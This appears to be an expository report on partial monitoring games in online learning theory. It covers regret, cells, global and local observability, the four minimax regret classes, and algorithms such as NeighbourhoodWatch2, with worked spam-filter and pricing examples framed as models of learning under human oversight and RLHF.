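# Partial monitoring games as a formal model of learning under human oversight

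## Learning without seeing the loss

Partial monitoring is a branch of machine learning theory about repeated decisions with poor feedback. Each choice the learner makes has a loss, which measures how bad the choice was, but the learner never sees it. It instead receives a signal that may carry a lot of information about the loss or none. The theory establishes when such a learner can still learn to choose well, and how fast. AI systems that people train or supervise are often in this position. For example, a chatbot that answers a medical question does not find out whether the patient recovered. It may get a rating from the reader or occasionally a correction from a doctor, but usually it gets nothing.

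The problem entered the literature through game theory. Rustichini (1999), in *Minimizing Regret*, studied repeated games in which a player cannot observe the opponent's move and sees only a random signal that depends on both moves. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer (2001), in *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss*, gave the problem its current two-matrix form. They also proved that some games have a strategy whose total loss over n rounds exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most the order of n^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and that in all other games any strategy can fall behind by an amount proportional to n.

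Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's (2000) technical report gives the example of a factory that can test an item only by destroying it. The factory loses by shipping a defective item and by destroying a working one. Customers complain late or not at all. While the factory runs well, testing very little seems best, but a breakdown then goes unnoticed for a long time. This is very close to the problem of how often to audit a machine that mostly works as intended.

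### The protocol

A finite partial monitoring game consists of two matrices, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The outcome is the hidden fact about a round that the learner does not control. When the learner takes action a and the outcome is i, its loss is the entry L(a, i) of the loss matrix L, and it sees the symbol Φ(a, i) from the feedback matrix Φ.

In the version of Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, the learner has both matrices from the start. An adversary secretly fixes a sequence of outcomes i₁, …, iₙ before play begins, where n, the horizon, is the number of rounds. Each round t then goes as follows:

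1. The learner picks an action aₜ, possibly at random, using only its own past actions and the symbols that followed them.
2. The action and the outcome iₜ together determine a loss L(aₜ, iₜ) and a symbol Φ(aₜ, iₜ).
3. The learner sees the symbol. It does not see the outcome or the loss, then or later.

The adversary is a way to get guarantees without assuming that the outcomes follow a pattern, and it need not represent anyone hostile. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) also treats a milder version in which each outcome is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. In both versions the outcomes do not depend on what the learner does, which is a real restriction when an overseer reacts to the learner.

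Bartók and colleagues point out that only the pattern of repeated symbols within a row of Φ matters, since the symbols themselves have no meaning. If a row has the same symbol in two columns, playing that row's action cannot distinguish those two outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári's first example is an email filter that can file a message as spam, deliver it, or, for a loss of c, say that it does not know and ask a person.

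| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Symbol if spam | Symbol if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Ask a person | c | c | "spam" | "legitimate" |

The two loss columns form the matrix L, and the two symbol columns form Φ. When the filter acts on its own, it receives the same blank symbol whether it was right or wrong. Only the row that always incurs a loss gives informative feedback.

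### Regret

Total loss is a poor yardstick for such a learner, because some sequences of outcomes are bad for everybody. If a fair coin decides which messages are spam, a filter that never asks will get about half of them wrong however clever it is. The theory therefore uses regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight:

Rₙ = Σₜ L(aₜ, iₜ) − minₐ Σₜ L(a, iₜ)

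Suppose that asking costs 0.6 and that five messages arrive.

| Round | Outcome | Action | Loss | Symbol seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | deliver | 1 | blank |
| 2 | legitimate | ask | 0.6 | "legitimate" |
| 3 | spam | ask | 0.6 | "spam" |
| 4 | spam | file as spam | 0 | blank |
| 5 | legitimate | file as spam | 1 | blank |

The losses add up to 3.2. Filing everything as spam would have given a total loss of 2, delivering everything 3, and asking every time 3. So the regret is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2.

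The learner cannot do this calculation, because it has only one "legitimate", one "spam" and three blanks. The blanks can be filled in eight ways, which put its total loss between 1.2 and 4.2 and its regret between −0.8 and 2.2. (Regret can be negative because the learner may switch between actions, while the benchmark has to stick to one.) But the learner can keep its regret low without knowing what it is. If it asks at random moments, the answers are a fair sample of all the mail, and it can use them to estimate whether filing or delivering would have done better so far.

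The regret of one run depends on luck and on the outcomes that happened to come up. To measure the difficulty of the game G itself, one takes the minimax regret:

R\*ₙ(G) = min over policies π of ( max over sequences i₁, …, iₙ of E[Rₙ] )

Here a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the expectation averages over the policy's randomness. The learner commits to a policy first, and regret is then measured on the worst sequence for that policy. If R\*ₙ(G) grows more slowly than n, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is a thousandth per round. Finite games fall into four classes by this growth rate, called trivial, easy, hard and hopeless.

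Low regret means only that the learner did about as well as the benchmark, and the benchmark may be terrible. If every answer a system can give would harm the user equally, its regret is zero. One fixed action is also a crude benchmark for an email filter that can read the message before it decides. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers a richer game in which the learner first sees a context, such as the text of the email, and the chances of each outcome depend on that context. The benchmark there is the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action based on the context. This setting is much closer to how anyone would use an AI system.

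### What full information and bandits still provide

Two older and better-known problems are special cases of partial monitoring. If there are two actions, A and B, each with a loss of 0 or 1, there are four outcomes, one for each combination of losses. The loss matrix is the same in both problems, and only the feedback differs.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
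| Loss of A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full information: symbol after either action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bandit: symbol after A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bandit: symbol after B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparison: symbol after either action | tie | B better | A better | tie |

Under full information, every column has its own symbol, so the learner can work out the loss of every action, as a weather forecaster can once the day's weather is known. In a multi-armed bandit, the feedback matrix equals the loss matrix, so the learner sees the loss of the action it played but has to guess the others. In partial monitoring, the learner sees neither the outcome nor, as Lattimore and Szepesvári stress, even the loss of the action it has just played.

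The comparison row, added here for illustration, shows that a learner can still do well without seeing its losses. With that feedback, it can never tell outcome 1 from outcome 4, so it can play a whole game without knowing whether its losses were low or high. But it always knows which action was better, and regret depends only on that.

Finite tables can become very large. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) note in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that a bandit with k arms and payouts of 0 or 1 needs 2^k outcomes, so a table for twenty arms has over a million columns. They prefer a linear formulation, in which the same bandit has only k dimensions. For oversight, small tables are mainly useful for showing what a learner could find out in principle, whatever algorithm it runs.

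### Human feedback and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a language model on people's judgements, though developers now combine it with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to the results. This separate model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would be more likely to prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers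 that score well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the reward model as an approximation to human preferences and the true reward as unobserved. The preferences are also fallible. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

RLHF fits the protocol fairly well in one respect. Lambert notes that a prompt and its answer usually make up a whole episode and that the answer does not influence the next prompt, so researchers sometimes call the set-up a bandit problem. Whether that name is right depends on how the loss is defined. In the last step, the language model gets a score after every answer, and if the goal were to maximise that score, this would be an ordinary bandit problem. If the goal is to give people what they actually want, the score is only a summary of judgements that people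 made earlier about other answers, so it is no longer the negative of the loss. Running the last step for longer produces more scores but no new evidence about what people want. For that goal, the human judgements are the feedback symbols, and the learner never observes the loss.

### Oversight as a game

The same translation works for other kinds of supervision.

| Part of the game | Under human oversight |
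|---|---|
| Action | An answer, a decision or a finished piece of work; also "ask a person" or "request a check" |
| Outcome | Whatever settles how good the action was and what the overseer reports: the true answer, the user's wishes, how carefully the overseer looked |
| Feedback symbol | A label, a comparison, an approval, the result of an audit, or silence |
| Loss | The real error or harm, plus the price of the person's time |

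The overseer does not have to be human. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, lists expert raters, other AI systems and automatic verifiers among the sources of preference labels. Asking the overseer is an action with a row in each matrix, and somebody has to choose a scale that measures both the loss from asking and the harm from a bad answer.

The outcome is the hardest entry to define. Since Φ is a fixed function of action and outcome, the outcome must include anything that can alter the feedback, including the overseer's mistakes. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer made a similar point about noisy observations, which their model covers without any statistical assumption about the noise. Suppose a careful rater rejects only wrong answers and a hurried one approves everything. A given answer then has four possible outcomes: right or wrong, with a careful or a hurried rater.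 Three of them produce "approved", and in one of those three the loss is 1. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and half the ratings are hurried, regardless of the answer, raters reject 10% of answers. If a tenth are wrong and every rater is careful, they also reject 10%. The learner cannot distinguish these two cases from approvals and rejections alone, however many ratings it collects.

The model assumes that the learner knows L. A reader may well object that training AI systems is hard precisely because nobody can write down what people want. The usual reply is to treat the unknown wishes as part of the outcome. If a user might want a short answer or a thorough one, those are two columns, and L only has to encode the uncontroversial fact that a long answer is bad for someone who wanted a short one. This works, but every further unknown multiplies the number of columns, and someone still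 has to list the possibilities in advance, so a wish that nobody thought of has no column. This is probably where the model is weakest as a picture of real oversight.

Few papers make this connection. Balagopalan and colleagues come close with two examples, a spam filter that can consult the recipient or an expert and a service that chooses between a cheap language model and an expensive one. When the service sends the cheap model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. Kosoy, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers agents that must question humans, at a penalty, to estimate a reward they do not perceive, and mentions partial monitoring as a closely related setting without states. Most of the dictionary above is this report's own application of the theory. The theorems hold for any pair of finite matrices, but they can't establish whether a matrix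 correctly describes a particular rater, reviewer or auditor, which depends on facts about that person.

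## When the loss can be inferred, and how fast

In a finite game, anyone who has the two matrices can check in advance whether the symbols give the learner enough information to keep its regret low. The same check shows how fast regret must grow.

Take a shop that sets prices, one of the main examples of Bartók and colleagues. Each buyer has a secret maximum price. If the shop asks for more than that, it makes no sale and loses a constant amount c. Otherwise the buyer pays, and the shop's loss is the difference between the buyer's maximum and the price. All the shop learns is whether the buyer bought. With three prices and c = 1, the game looks like this:

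| Price | Loss if maximum is low | Loss if middle | Loss if high | Symbol if low | Symbol if middle | Symbol if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | sale | sale | sale |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | no sale | sale | sale |
| High | 1 | 1 | 0 | no sale | no sale | sale |

After a sale at the low price, the shop can't tell whether it has lost 0, 1 or 2. An AI agent can be in the same position when it decides how much to do without asking. If the user has an unstated limit and objects only when the agent exceeds it, an agent that does little never hears an objection and never learns how much more the user would have welcomed.

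### Cells and neighbours

Over a whole game, the average loss of a fixed action depends only on how often each outcome occurred. Write uᵢ for the share of rounds with outcome i. For the shop, the possible shares fill a triangle with one corner per outcome, and each price is the best choice in some part of the triangle. That part is the price's cell. In general, the cell of action a is

C_a = { u : Σᵢ (L_ai − L_bi) uᵢ ≤ 0 for every action b }

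The shop's three cells meet at one point, where 50% of buyers have a low maximum, 25% a middle one and 25% a high one. Every price loses 0.75 per buyer at that point. A border between each pair of cells runs outwards from it. For example, the border between the low and high prices includes the mix of 60% low, 10% middle and 30% high, where both prices lose 0.7 per buyer and the middle price loses 0.9.

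Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border of the largest possible dimension. In a triangle, that border is a line, so cells that touch only at a point don't count. All three pairs of prices are neighbours.

A dominated action is never optimal, so its cell is empty. A market study that cost the shop 1 per buyer would be dominated, because the best price never loses more than 0.75 on average. A degenerate action has a flat cell, so it is optimal only where other actions tie with it. An example would be a survey that reveals the buyer's maximum, at a loss of 0.5 if that maximum is low and 1 if it is middle or high. The survey's loss is always halfway between the losses of the low and high prices, so its cell is the border between theirs. Some other action always does at least as well on average as a dominated or degenerate one, but a learner may still need to play such an action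 for the information it provides.

Neighbours matter because the learner only needs to compare neighbouring actions. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) point out in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* that every suboptimal action has a neighbour with a smaller expected loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári quantify this by proving that if some action beats action *a* by a certain margin, then a neighbour of *a* beats *a* by at least a fixed fraction of that margin. The fraction depends only on the game.

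### Why differences are enough

Regret depends only on differences between losses, so the learner does not need to estimate the loss of every action from the symbols. This is why the learner in the earlier comparison game can do well without knowing whether its losses are low or high. Adding the same number to every loss in a column changes the loss of every action equally whenever that outcome occurs, which leaves the regret of any sequence of play unchanged. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) uses this fact to turn one game into a simpler one with the same regret.

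### Global and local observability

In most games no single symbol reveals a difference, and the learner has to combine symbols from several actions. Two actions a and b are globally observable if there is a function v, which assigns a number to every pair of action and symbol, such that

Σ_c v(c, Φ_ci) = L_ai − L_bi for every outcome i

Imagine that the learner could play all its actions at once against the same hidden outcome. It would look up the number for each symbol it saw, add them up, and get the exact difference in loss. (In reality it plays one action per round, which makes the estimate noisy but not wrong on average.) For the high price minus the low price, whose losses differ by 1, 0 and −2, this table works:

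| | No sale | Sale |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | never occurs | 0 |
| Middle price | 0 | −1 |
| High price | 1 | −1 |

For example, if the buyer's maximum is in the middle, the middle price would sell and the high price wouldn't. The sum is then −1 + 1 = 0, as it should be.

A game is globally observable if such a function exists for every pair of neighbours. Solving a set of linear equations, one per outcome, either finds the function for a given pair or shows that none exists.

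Local observability also requires the function v to use only actions that are optimal wherever a and b are both optimal. These are a and b themselves, duplicates of them, and degenerate actions that lie between them. Bartók and colleagues showed that the loss of any such action is a weighted average of the losses of a and b. When those two losses are nearly equal, playing one of these actions for information therefore adds little loss compared with playing the better of a and b.

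The shop passes this test for two of its three pairs of prices. It can compare the low and middle prices from sales at the middle price alone, and the middle and high prices from sales at those two. To compare the low and high prices locally, it could use only the feedback from those two prices. Every buyer accepts the low price, and buyers with a low or middle maximum all refuse the high one, so the shop sees the same feedback from both groups. But the difference in loss between the two prices is 1 for buyers with a low maximum and 0 for buyers with a middle one. No numbers assigned to the feedback symbols can produce both differences, so the game is not locally observable, though it is globally observable.

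### The four classes

Lattimore and Szepesvári's classification theorem covers every finite game. The last column applies it to the shop with different sets of options.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Shop in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No two actions are neighbours | 0 | One price only |
| Easy | There are neighbours, and the game is locally observable | order √n, up to a logarithmic factor | Three prices and the survey |
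| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | order n^(2/3) | Three prices |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | order n | Low and high prices only |

No finite game has a minimax regret that grows at a rate between these, such as n^0.6 or n^0.9. The examples also show that an option that looks useless can change how hard a game is. The survey is never the uniquely best action, but adding it makes the shop's problem easy. The middle price is clearly the worst of the three around the 60/10/30 mix, but removing it makes the problem hopeless.

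The amount an observer sees is a poor guide to a game's class. Bartók and colleagues describe a game with two actions and six outcomes in which the symbols identify the first four outcomes exactly. Outcomes 5 and 6 share a symbol, and the second action is better in both, by 3 in outcome 5 and by 5 in outcome 6. The learner always knows which action was better in a round but can't learn which is better overall. Suppose outcome 1, where the first action is better by 5, occurs in four rounds out of nine. If outcome 5 occurs in the other five, the first action is better by 5/9 per round on average. If outcome 6 occurs instead, the second action is better by the same amount, but the learner sees the same symbols. In human oversight, a reviewer who reliably picks the better of two answers may likewise leave a system unable to learn which kind of answer to prefer, if the reviewer's reports can't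 distinguish small mistakes from large ones.

### Where the rates come from

In a trivial game one action is optimal under every outcome, and a learner that always plays it has no regret.

Antos and colleagues proved that worst-case regret in all other games is at least of order √n. Even if every round is informative, random variation leaves an error of about 1/√n in any average over n rounds. If two actions differ by only that much, the learner can't reliably tell which is better. Choosing the wrong one for n rounds adds about n × 1/√n = √n to the regret.

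With local observability, the learner can achieve this lower bound, and *An adaptive algorithm* explains why. Detecting a difference of δ between two neighbouring actions takes about 1/δ² observations. The learner gets these observations by playing the two actions, so each adds at most δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/δ. The total also can't exceed δn, the regret from playing the worse action in all n rounds. The smaller of 1/δ and δn is at most √n for any δ.

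In a hard game, the learner has to pay for its information at a rate that doesn't shrink. Consider two worlds for the shop on either side of the 60/10/30 mix:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a low, middle and high maximum | 65%, 5%, 30% | 55%, 15%, 30% |
| Average loss at the low price | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average loss at the high price | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average loss at the middle price | 0.95 | 0.85 |
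| Sales at the low price | 100% | 100% |
| Sales at the high price | 30% | 30% |
| Sales at the middle price | 35% | 45% |

The low price is best in world A and the high price is best in world B. Only the middle price produces symbols at different rates in the two worlds, and it loses at least 0.15 more per buyer than the best price.

How often should a learner pay for such a test? Suppose that each informative play costs 1. After m of them, the learner's estimate of the difference is still off by about 1/√m. If it then picks the action that looks better and sticks to it, a mistake can cost about 1/√m in each of the n rounds. The total is about

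m + n/√m

For a million rounds this gives:

| Informative plays (m) | Cost of the plays | Cost of remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The minimum is at m = (n/2)^(2/3), so both the number of informative plays and the regret are of order n^(2/3). The curve is fairly flat there, so a learner that tests somewhat too much or too little does nearly as well. The share of rounds it has to use for tests falls as the horizon grows, from about 1% for a million rounds to about 0.1% for a billion.

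This calculation assumes a learner that tests first and then commits. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that spreading out the tests and stopping when the answer is clear does not improve the rate in the worst case. They start with two neighbours that are not locally observable and a mix of outcomes u in the middle of their shared border. When no suitable v exists, by linear algebra there is a direction w in which shifting the mix changes which neighbour is better, but not how often any symbol appears under the actions that local observability allows. The two worlds are u − Δw and u + Δw, where Δ is the difference in loss per round.

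Let m be the expected number of plays of other actions in the first world. Up to constants, the learner's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least

m + nΔ · exp(−CΔ²m)

where C depends on the game. The first term is the price of the informative plays. The second is the cost of confusing the two worlds, which fades only when m is well above 1/Δ². The adversary picks Δ of about n^(−1/3). If m is below n^(2/3), then Δ²m stays bounded and the second term is of order n × n^(−1/3) = n^(2/3). If m is larger, the first term already exceeds n^(2/3). In one of the two worlds, the learner must therefore have a regret of at least that order. For a million rounds, the dangerous difference is about 0.01, which takes some 10,000 informative plays to detect.

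For hopeless games the construction is the same, except that the shift w must not change how often the learner sees each symbol, whichever action it plays. Such a shift exists whenever the game is not globally observable. The learner then can't tell the two worlds apart however long it plays, so it behaves identically in both, and the adversary has no reason to make Δ small. Whatever the learner plays, its losses above the optimum in the two worlds add up to at least Δ per round, so over n rounds its regret is at least nΔ/2 in one of them. For example, a shop that can charge only the low or the high price can't tell worlds A and B apart. Here Δ is 0.05, so over a million buyers the shop must lose at least 25,000 more than necessary in one of the two worlds.

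### A million rounds

Setting all constants to 1 gives a first impression of the classes at n = 1,000,000.

| Class | Regret | Regret per round | Growth in regret if n becomes 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | none |
| Easy | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 times |
| Hard | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 22 times |
| Hopeless | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 times |

The constants can matter as much as the game's class. For an easy game without degenerate or duplicate actions, *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) gives a regret bound of s·k^(3/2)·√(2n log k) over n rounds, where k is the number of actions and s is the largest number of different symbols any one action can produce. With three actions and two symbols, the bound is about 15,400 for a million rounds. For globally observable games, *An information-theoretic approach to minimax regret in partial monitoring* (Lattimore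 and Szepesvári, 2019) proves a bound of 3(nkV)^(2/3)(log k / 2)^(1/3), where V is the largest absolute value of the function v. With three actions and V = 1, this is about 51,000 for a million rounds. The two bounds therefore differ by a factor of a little over three, although n^(1/2) and n^(2/3) differ by a factor of ten. Both are upper bounds, and a good algorithm may do much better in a particular game.

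V is large when the learner has to infer a difference through a long chain of symbols. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper gives an example with only two actions, in which the better action alternates from one outcome to the next. Each symbol covers two adjacent outcomes, except that the outcomes at the two ends have a symbol of their own. The second action's pairs are shifted by one outcome from the first's, so the symbols overlap and form a chain. The numbers in v have to grow by 2 with each step along it. The game is easy, but with F symbols and a long enough horizon its minimax regret is at least (F − 1)/45 · √n, so a finer set of symbols makes it harder.

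In the worst case, V can grow much faster than that. Lattimore and Szepesvári's general upper bound is V ≤ √d · (1 + k)^(d/2) for k actions and d outcomes, and they believe that exponential growth in d is unavoidable. With three actions and twenty outcomes, the bound is about 4.7 million, which makes the resulting guarantee too weak to be useful at any realistic horizon. This matters for models of oversight because every new uncertainty about the user or the reviewer multiplies the number of outcomes, so a large game may belong to the easy class and still be unlearnable in practice.

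### Algorithms that reach the rates

The function v describes what would happen if the learner played every action at once. To use it with one action per round, algorithms rely on importance weighting. In round t the learner draws its action Aₜ from a distribution Pₜ that gives every action some chance. It sees the symbol Φₜ, looks up v(Aₜ, Φₜ) and divides by the probability of the action it drew:

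estimate = v(Aₜ, Φₜ) / Pₜ(Aₜ)

When the estimate is averaged over the draw, the probabilities cancel and leave Σ_c v(c, Φ_ci), the true difference in loss. Suppose the shop charges the low, middle and high prices with probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, and a buyer with a middle maximum comes in. The high and low prices have the same loss for this buyer, so the true difference between them is 0. With the table above, the shop's estimate is 0 if it charged the low price, −1/0.1 = −10 if it charged the middle one, and 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 if it charged the high one. A single estimate can be far off, but the average is correct, since 0.45 × 0 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.45 × (1/0.45) = 0.

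Rare tests produce large estimates, such as the estimate of −10. An action that the learner plays with probability p produces estimates of size 1/p, and their squares average about 1/p.

To turn the estimates into choices, a common method is exponential weights. The learner keeps a running total of each action's estimated loss relative to some reference action, and plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(−η × total). The learning rate η controls how quickly it reacts. Up to constants, the regret of this method is at most (log k)/η plus η times the sum of the squared estimates. If the learner also reserves a share γ of its rounds for tests, the squares are about 1/γ each, and the regret is about

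γn + (log k)/η + ηn/γ

The best choice of η reduces the last two terms to about √(n/γ), and then the best γ is about n^(−1/3). The learner therefore makes about γn = n^(2/3) tests, and its regret is of the same order, as in the earlier calculation. This guarantee holds for any fixed sequence of outcomes, including one that changes halfway through, which is not true for a learner that tests first and then commits.

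In an easy game, reserved tests would be wasteful. Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm for this class, NeighbourhoodWatch2, gets its information from the actions it would play anyway:

1. For each action, it keeps a separate set of exponential weights over that action and its neighbours. These local weights amount to advice on where to move from that action.
2. It looks for an overall distribution that stays the same when one follows all the local advice at once.
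3. If there are degenerate or duplicate actions, it moves some probability to them from the neighbours they lie between, in proportions that leave the expected loss unchanged.
4. It mixes in a little uniform play, draws an action, and updates all the local comparisons with importance-weighted estimates.

The second step limits the noise in the estimates. If the local advice moves much probability from one action to a neighbour, the overall distribution must play that neighbour often, so the estimates that matter most are also the most accurate. The share of uniform play can then be as small as 1/√n, and the regret is of order √n. Earlier versions lacked the third step. Without it, the algorithm would play degenerate actions only during uniform play, which is too rare when those actions provide the information.

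### Why optimism fails

Many bandit algorithms explore through optimism, which means playing the action with the lowest average loss that is still plausible. Playing an overrated action corrects the mistake in a bandit, because the learner sees that action's loss, but in partial monitoring it may reveal nothing, so the mistake can persist.

No mix of outcomes makes a dominated action the best choice, so an optimistic learner never plays it, even if it is the only action that gives any information. For example, an optimistic spam filter would never ask a person if asking were a dominated action.

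An action can also go unused merely because it looks bad under current beliefs. Suppose the shop knows that 30% of buyers have a high maximum, and thinks that between 2% and 18% have a middle one. The high price then loses exactly 0.70 per buyer, the low price between 0.62 and 0.78, and the middle price at least 0.82. The optimistic choice is the low price. Every buyer accepts it, so the shop learns nothing and chooses it again for the next buyer. If the true share of buyers with a middle maximum is 15%, the shop loses an unnecessary 0.05 per buyer, or 50,000 over a million buyers. An agent gets stuck in the same way if it does little because that might be what the user wants, and sees no reason to change because the user doesn't object.

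Thompson sampling, another standard method, draws one plausible mix of outcomes at random and plays the best action for it. It never plays a dominated action either, and Lattimore and Szepesvári show that it can have linear regret. Kirschner and colleagues instead use information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected regret against the information it gives.

A learner can also test too much. If it keeps running tests until it is confident which of two neighbours is better, and the two are exactly tied, it never stops. In a hard game these tests keep adding regret, and *An adaptive algorithm* points out that the total is then linear too. Its remedy is to cap how often the learner may play an action purely for information. The cap grows in proportion to t^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of rounds so far.

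### From n^(3/4) to the full theorem

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer had already separated the hopeless games from the rest, and had given an algorithm whose regret in the rest is at most about n^(3/4). In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the same algorithm achieves n^(2/3). They also showed that no algorithm does better in one of these games, a version of the spam filter that can ask for labels. Full-information games and bandits allow √n regret, but nobody knew which other games did.

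Antos and colleagues answered the question for almost all games with two outcomes. In such games, every action reveals either the outcome or nothing. They classify a game by removing the actions that are never uniquely best and ordering the rest by their loss under the first outcome. When two adjacent actions both reveal nothing, the game is hard if any action, even a removed one, reveals the outcome, and hopeless if none does. Otherwise the game is easy, or trivial if only one action is left. The proof did not cover games with informative degenerate actions, but they conjectured that the theorem would also hold for these games if one kept those actions in the ordering.

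In 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári introduced local observability and extended the classification to any number of outcomes, assuming that the outcomes come from a fixed distribution. A year later, Foster and Rakhlin published the first NeighborhoodWatch algorithm, for outcomes that an adversary chooses. A 2014 journal overview by Bartók and colleagues brought these results together, but its theorem for adversarial outcomes still left out games with degenerate or duplicate actions.

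Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap in 2018, and their result agrees with the conjecture. They also found mistakes in the earlier work, though none changed the four rates. Two published analyses of NeighborhoodWatch had swapped an expectation and a maximum, and the earlier lower-bound proof had left out the information a learner can get from actions that lie between two neighbours.

In 2019, Lattimore and Szepesvári sharpened the theorem by removing the logarithmic factor for easy games, so the rate is exactly of order √n. For easy games without degenerate or duplicate actions, they also gave the first bounds whose constants depend only on the size of the game. Their proof showed that a suitable algorithm exists but did not construct one. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* supplied one soon afterwards.

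Regret can be lower outside the worst case, in which the difference between two actions shrinks as the horizon grows. Bartók and colleagues proved in 2012 that even a hard game allows regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, if the outcomes come from a distribution that stays away from the troublesome borders. *Exploration by Optimization with Hybrid Regularizers* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda, 2024) gives algorithms whose regret grows only with log n, in hard games as well as easy ones, if the gap between the best action and the others is fixed. The same algorithms stay within logarithmic factors of the worst-case rates if the outcomes turn out to be adversarial, so the learner doesn't have to know in advance which situation it is in. Their regret bound for hard games is proportional to log n divided by the square of the smallest gap. This is far better than n^(2/3) in the long run if the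 gap is a tenth, but the advantage may take a very long time to show if the gap is a thousandth.

The same classes appear in richer models. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) establishes them for linear games with random outcomes, and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) covers linear games with adversarial outcomes. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, the split between easy and hard games also holds for learners that see a context before they act. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) checks the two observability conditions and uses the theorem to derive regret rates for systems that rank items but see feedback only on the top few.

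Hopeless games remain the least understood. Every algorithm has linear regret in the worst case, but some lose much less per round than others, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Rustichini's original definition of regret is less strict because it compares the learner with what is achievable given its feedback. Lattimore and Szepesvári list a refined measure for these games as an open problem.

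## Paying a person for a label

The email filter that can ask a person is about the smallest game with an overseer in it, and its class depends on one number, the price c of asking. With two outcomes, a mix of outcomes is just the share of spam, p. Delivering everything loses p per message, filing everything as spam loses 1 − p, and asking every time loses c. Marking which of these is lowest at each p gives the cells:

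```
share of spam   0       0.2         0.5         0.8     1
c = 0           |------------------ask------------------|
c = 0.2         |deliver|----------ask----------|-file--|
c = 0.5         |------deliver------*-------file--------|
c = 0.7         |------deliver------|-------file--------|
```

The star is the one mix, half spam and half legitimate, at which asking for 0.5 ties with both guesses.

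### The price that changes the class

Lattimore and Szepesvári state the regret rates for this game, and the cells explain them.

If asking is free, it is the best action at every mix of outcomes. Each guess ties with asking only at one end of the line, so both guesses are degenerate and the game has no neighbouring actions. The game is therefore trivial, and a filter that always asks has no regret.

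When the price c is above 0 and below 1/2, asking has a cell in the middle of the line, from p = c to p = 1 − c. This cell lies between those of the two guesses, so each guess is a neighbour of asking but no longer of the other guess. The filter therefore has to compare each guess only with asking, and the answers it gets by asking are enough for that. For example, it estimates the loss of delivering minus the loss of asking by scoring 1 − c for the answer "spam" and −c for the answer "legitimate". The game is therefore locally observable, which makes it an easy game, with regret of order √n.

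When a label costs more than 1/2, asking is dominated, because either delivering or filing has a lower expected loss whatever the share of spam. Delivering and filing are now neighbours, and neither reveals whether a message is spam. Delivering loses 1 more than filing on spam and 1 less on legitimate mail, so the filter cannot estimate the difference between their losses from these two actions alone. It can still estimate the difference by asking, so the game is globally observable and hard, with regret of order n^(2/3).

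When c = 1/2, asking is never uniquely best, as in the dominated case. But its loss of 1/2 is the average of the two guesses' losses, 0 and 1, whichever outcome occurs. Asking is therefore a degenerate action that lies between two neighbours, the guesses. Local observability allows the learner to use such actions, so the game is easy. For one game with an informative degenerate action, Antos and colleagues could only place the regret between √n and n^(2/3).

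A higher price can change the rate of learning, rather than only multiplying the cost by a constant, because the price determines which comparison is difficult. At either price below, telling apart two actions whose losses differ by δ takes about 1/δ² labels.

| | Asking costs 0.4 | Asking costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult comparison | Deliver or ask, near 40% spam | Deliver or file, near 50% spam |
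| Labels needed if the difference is 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Extra loss per label | At most 0.01 | About 0.1 |
| Cost of finding out | 100 | About 1,000 |
| Cost of finding out if the difference is 0.001 | 1,000 | About 100,000 |

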